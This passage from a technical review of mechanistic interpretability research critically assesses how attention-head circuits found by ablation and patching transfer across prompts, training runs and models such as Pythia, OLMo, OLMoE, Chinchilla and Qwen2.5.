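The best evidence that a head's influence can extend beyond the prompts used to find it comes from *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026). Li and colleagues selected heads in Pythia-410M using strings of symbols, then removed them while the model answered questions about written reports.

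Each symbolic prompt contained a mix of 200 Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As and a request for one of two words, such as "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. Li and colleagues measured how much the logit difference between the two words changed when the mix changed from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to 150 Bs and 50 Cs. They call this change the count effect.

To select heads, they scored each set in two ways. One score measures how much of the count effect disappears when the heads' outputs at the last position are set to zero. The other measures how closely the effect returns when those outputs are replaced with their averages from prompts with the opposite counts:

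removal = 1 − |effect left after ablation| / |count effect|

recovery = 1 − |count effect − change caused by patching| / |count effect|

Suppose the count effect is 2 logits. If ablation reduces it to 0.3 logits, the removal score is 0.85. If patching shifts the output by 1.5 logits in the right direction, the recovery score is 0.75. A shift of 2.5 logits overshoots by 0.5 and also scores 0.75, while a shift of 1 logit in the wrong direction scores −0.5. Li and colleagues patched in both directions and averaged the two recovery scores.

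The search then had three stages:

1. Rank all 384 heads by how much their direct contribution to the logit difference changes with the counts, and keep the top 192.
2. Intervene on each of these heads alone, and keep 48.
3. Build a set one head at a time, up to 12, always adding the head that gives the whole set the best average of removal and recovery.

The number of heads in the final set depended heavily on the order of the symbols:

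| Order | Count effect, logits | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.24 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| All Cs first | 1.97 | 12 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Alternating | 1.66 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Random | 3.18 | about 7 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Random sets of heads with the same number per layer removed only 2% to 7% of the effect. The selected heads removed an average of 61% to 84% on counts that Li and colleagues had not used to find them.

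#### The test on written reports

For the natural-language test, the model read 16 reports about an item that was in one of two states, such as open or closed. It was then asked a yes-or-no question about whether one state had more support than the other. Some reports were negated, so "the item is not closed" counted as support for "open". Each state word occurred equally often, so the model could not find the answer by counting words. Li and colleagues also asked every question in reverse, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%.

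Pythia-410M chose the right answer 77.2% of the time, and got both versions of a question right 60.4% of the time. Li and colleagues then removed eight heads:

| How they chose the eight heads | Accuracy lost, percentage points | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| On symbolic yes/no prompts | 8.2 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| On written reports | 15.2 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| At random, from matching layers | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

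The model's accuracy was 27.2 points above chance. Removing the symbolic heads eliminated about 30% of that margin, while removing the heads selected on written reports eliminated 56%. The test reports used new pairs of states and new wording, so the heads selected on reports are unlikely to have had an advantage merely because the sentences were familiar.

An expanded study with eight subject areas gave similar results. Removing heads selected on symbols lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in Pythia-410M (from 75.2%), 8.6 in Pythia-1B (from 80.5%) and 4.9 in GPT-2 (from 68.1%). Each model had its own set of heads, so the selection procedure worked in three models, but this doesn't show that they share a mechanism. The causal part used one random seed, and Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for each model's average.

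The main uncertainty is whether the heads help the model weigh evidence or just help it write "yes" or "no", since both the symbolic prompts and the written reports asked for one of those two words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these explanations. A useful next test would be to remove the same heads while the model answers yes/no questions that involve no counting.

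#### Where the transfer fails

Some changes to the symbolic prompts made more difference than switching to written reports. When eight heads were selected on one ordering and tested on another, recovery ranged from −0.84 to +0.89. At the lower end, patching the heads left the output further from its target than not patching them.

A negative score doesn't necessarily mean that the heads pushed the answer the wrong way, because overshooting also lowers the score. A smaller miss can also produce a negative score when the count effect is small. With all Bs first, the effect is 0.24 logits, so missing the target by 0.44 gives a score of about −0.84. The same miss on the random ordering would give +0.86. Even so, the range of scores rules out the claim that these heads respond to the counts in the same way whatever the order.

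Transfer also depends on the answer words. Heads selected with "various" and "successful" had a removal score of 0.77 when the words were "yes" and "no", but only 0.38 with "cat" and "dog". In a larger scan of 256 word pairs across the four orderings, only 6% of combinations reached 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery, though many of the others may still have had some effect.

### What two models can have in common

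Comparing models raises a further problem, because head 5 in one model has no special relation to head 5 in another. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, even for two copies of a model trained from different random starting points. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which heads can correspond instead:

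| Axis | Heads in two models correspond if they |
|---|---|
| Functional | do the same thing |
| Developmental | form at a similar point in training |
| Positional | are at a similar depth |
| Relational | interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | occupy a similar region or structure in the space of weights |

Trott regards the functional axis as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other axes as additional evidence. The axes compare models, so the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku come first. We need to know what a head does across prompts in one model before we can say which function another model should share.

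Trott tried out two of the axes on previous-token heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine copies of each model that differed only in their random seeds. At 16 points in training, Trott measured each head's average attention to the preceding token in English stories.

The heads were much more consistent in when they formed than in where. Strong attention to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. A single curve for all the models explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. In the smallest model, however, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others, and their depth showed little consistency across sizes.

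The curves for different copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for different sizes 0.95. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be strongly correlated, so the narrow time window is better evidence than these figures. Because Trott measured only attention, the study doesn't establish that the heads have the same function in the models' predictions.

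### The same task in three models

Xu (2026) tested function more directly in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, comparing Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on four tasks, including IOI. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only 8 of its 64 expert blocks, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token.

Xu looked for heads that attend like the previous-token heads, induction heads, name movers and S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Xu replaced the outputs of each group with their averages and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

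| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover-like | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition-like | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models scored the right name above the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts, but each depended most on a different type of head. The name-mover-like and S-inhibition-like heads that Xu lists are in layers 8 to 14 of every model. In Trott's terms, position is fairly consistent across the models, but heads with the same attention pattern do not have the same function in the task.

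The 82-point drop in Pythia probably isn't due to general damage to the model, since removing the same previous-token heads had no effect on its accuracy at picking a plausible end year for an event. But the heads aren't specific to IOI, since removing them lowered accuracy by 28 points on continuing sequences such as days of the week.

#### Why removing name-mover-like heads might help

Removing the heads with the right attention pattern raised Pythia's accuracy by 7 points, which suggests that such heads can be useless or even harmful. But removing random heads from the same layers also raised accuracy, by 2.7 points on average with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the 7-point gain is barely distinguishable from chance. Xu interprets the pattern in these heads as accompanying the task without causing the answer.

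Another possible explanation is that the Pythia group contains both name movers and negative name movers, since Xu's attention test can't distinguish them.

The name-mover-like heads may also act as backups, since they seem to matter once the S-inhibition-like heads are gone. Removing both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition-like heads alone, and made the model score the wrong name higher than the right one on average. A comparison with ten random heads would show how much of the extra damage comes from removing more of the model.

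#### Accuracy and the choice between names

Accuracy is a poor measure of OLMoE's choice between names. The model almost always ranked the right name above the wrong one, but on about 41% of prompts it ranked some other word above both. An ablation that raises accuracy by 26 points may therefore only make the model less likely to continue with a word such as "the".

Removing the S-inhibition-like heads changed OLMoE's accuracy by only 0.6 points, but lowered its logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. By that second measure, the heads contribute most of the model's preference for the right name, so the claim that OLMoE doesn't rely on them for IOI holds only for accuracy.

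#### The ratio that fell from infinity to 4.8

Xu first compared each group with one random set of heads from the same layers. For the S-inhibition-like heads in OLMo, that random set raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu called the ratio of the group's effect to the random set's effect infinite. Ten random sets lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, which brings the ratio down to 4.8, but a later summary in the paper still gives it as infinite.

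Dividing by the average effect of random sets is misleading whenever that average is close to zero. It also ignores how much the random sets differ. The last column below measures the gap between the selected heads and the average random set in standard deviations of the random sets:

| Model and heads | Selected heads | Ten random sets, mean ± standard deviation | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
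|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, S-inhibition-like | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| OLMoE, name-mover-like | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, S-inhibition-like | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| OLMo, name-mover-like | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

OLMoE's name-mover-like heads stand out far more than any other group when measured by the ratio, but only about as much as Pythia's S-inhibition-like heads when measured by the gap. With ten random sets, the p-value can't be below 1/11 (about 0.09), so even the clearest of these results needs more sets.

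#### Whether GPT-2 small can do the task

Xu also writes that GPT-2 small does not solve IOI. The model Xu tested gave the right name as its top answer 13% of the time and ranked it above the wrong name 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

Both studies counted how often the right name had the higher logit, so the metric can't explain the difference between 57% and 99.3%. The prompts probably don't explain it either. Xu used one template, "When … and … went to the …, … gave a … to", which closely matches the standard example from Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, all of which I assume were equally common. If GPT-2 small had failed on 43% of the prompts from one of them, its overall error rate would have been at least 2.9%, not 0.7%.

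The studies probably used different models. In a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), "GPT-2 124M" refers to a model with the same size and architecture as GPT-2 small but trained separately on a different web dataset, FineWeb. The IOI paper doesn't identify the weights it used, so this is an inference, but it would resolve the conflict. The figures would then not be evidence against the original IOI circuit, but they would show that two models with the same architecture can differ greatly in whether they learn the task.

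#### The other tasks

Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model depend on the same type of head to a comparable degree. But OLMo and OLMoE look like an exception on the variable-binding task, in which the model reads where two people live and must complete a sentence about one of them. In both models, removing previous-token heads did more damage than removing the task-specific group. It lowered accuracy by 32.0 points from 79.0% in OLMo and by 37.6 points from 91.0% in OLMoE, about 41% of the original accuracy in each case. The two models have similar training data and, apart from the experts, similar architectures.

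Variable binding also gives a clearer example of harmful heads than IOI does. In Pythia, removing the five heads that seemed to attend in the right pattern raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the text. When Xu excluded such heads and selected five others, removing those lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. Excluding heads that attended mainly to the first token failed in OLMo, where several such heads also helped with the task. Xu therefore recommends ablating heads individually instead of relying on a filter.

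The paper proposes that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many tasks, because these heads were the most important group for OLMoE in three of the four tasks. The evidence for this is weak. In the end-year task, removing previous-token heads lowered performance by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the task-specific heads, but the task-specific heads had the larger effect on the logit difference. OLMo, which has no experts, also relied on previous-token heads for variable binding.

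#### Differences between training runs

Even models that differ only in their random seed can use different heads, so differences between Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE need not come from their architecture or data. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. In one copy, the important heads were four in layer 0, and removing them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%. In another, the search selected heads in layers 6 and 7. Removing the heads in those same positions from the first copy had almost no effect.

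The reverse test was less clear. Removing the four layer-0 heads from the second copy lowered its accuracy from 53% to 25%, about as much as removing its own selected heads. Xu takes this as a sign that both copies share these four heads. But if the numbering is arbitrary, as Trott argues, two copies would rarely share the same four of 16 heads by chance, since there are 1,820 possible sets. Removing other layer-0 heads from the second copy might lower its accuracy just as much, and the random control didn't test this because its heads came from layers 6 and 7. Xu has only one training run of each of the three larger models, so the main study can't show whether their differences would hold with a different seed.

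### A model with 70 billion parameters

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* uses multiple-choice questions to test whether methods developed on small models still work on the largest Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. Direct logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching all worked and led to a group of "correct letter" heads. These heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it.

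This result concerns whether methods transfer, not whether a circuit does. The versions of Chinchilla with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter only 25% and 26% of the time, about chance, while the largest version reached 68%. The family therefore had no smaller model with a working circuit to compare with the largest model's.

The researchers were less successful at explaining the heads than at finding them. On ordinary questions, they could reduce a head's queries, keys and values to three dimensions each without losing performance. The queries and keys seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "third item". When the researchers replaced the labels A to D with random letters, this account explained only part of the heads' behaviour, so a description that works on every standard question may still depend on the familiar labels.

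The correct letter heads resemble the answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since both copy the label of the right answer. They therefore correspond on Trott's functional axis, though only for multiple-choice questions. The correct letter heads are described as finding the label by the answer's position in a list, and the Haiku head by a feature for correct answers, but nobody has tested both in the same way.

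### Grouped-query attention and the counting of heads

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head still has its own queries and attention pattern. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this design concentrates circuits in fewer heads. The study compares three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models that share them. It counts how many ablations are needed to do 80% of the possible damage to a task:

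| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts that all models in the family know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Pythia-160M could not do the induction task, so its result on that task is not relevant to the comparison. The text at one point gives the number of ablations for factual recall in the smallest Qwen model as eight instead of one.

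The number of heads a task depends on would affect how easily researchers could find a circuit in a new model, though it isn't one of Trott's five axes. The counts for the two families don't measure the same thing because, according to the paper's appendix, removing one set of shared keys and values in Qwen disables every head that uses it, which is six heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven in the other two. The five highest-scoring "heads" for IOI in each Qwen model all belong to a single group.

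Counting individual heads instead of ablations changes the comparison, because one ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B disables six heads. For IOI, that one ablation did the same damage as disabling two heads in Pythia-1.4B. For induction, Qwen's six ablations could disable up to 36 heads if each affected a different group, compared with 22 in Pythia. Only the difference in factual recall remains large, at 6 heads in Qwen and 50 in Pythia.

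That difference may reflect general damage to the model. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for both IOI and factual recall are in layer 0, and every later layer builds on what layer 0 writes. As a control for IOI, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which doesn't test whether removing other layer-0 heads would have been equally harmful. The same top heads were important for easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh takes as a sign of a stable circuit, but heads that the model needs for almost any text would give the same result.

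The IOI scores are also low before any ablation. Pythia-1.4B had a logit difference of only 0.41, which makes the right name about 1.5 times as likely as the wrong one. Xu measured 4.00 for the smaller Pythia 1B on similar sentences. With so low a baseline, an ablation that lowers the logit difference by only 0.33 counts as 80% damage.

Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, and they were given differently worded prompts for factual recall. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. Researchers would also need to remove one query head at a time in both models.
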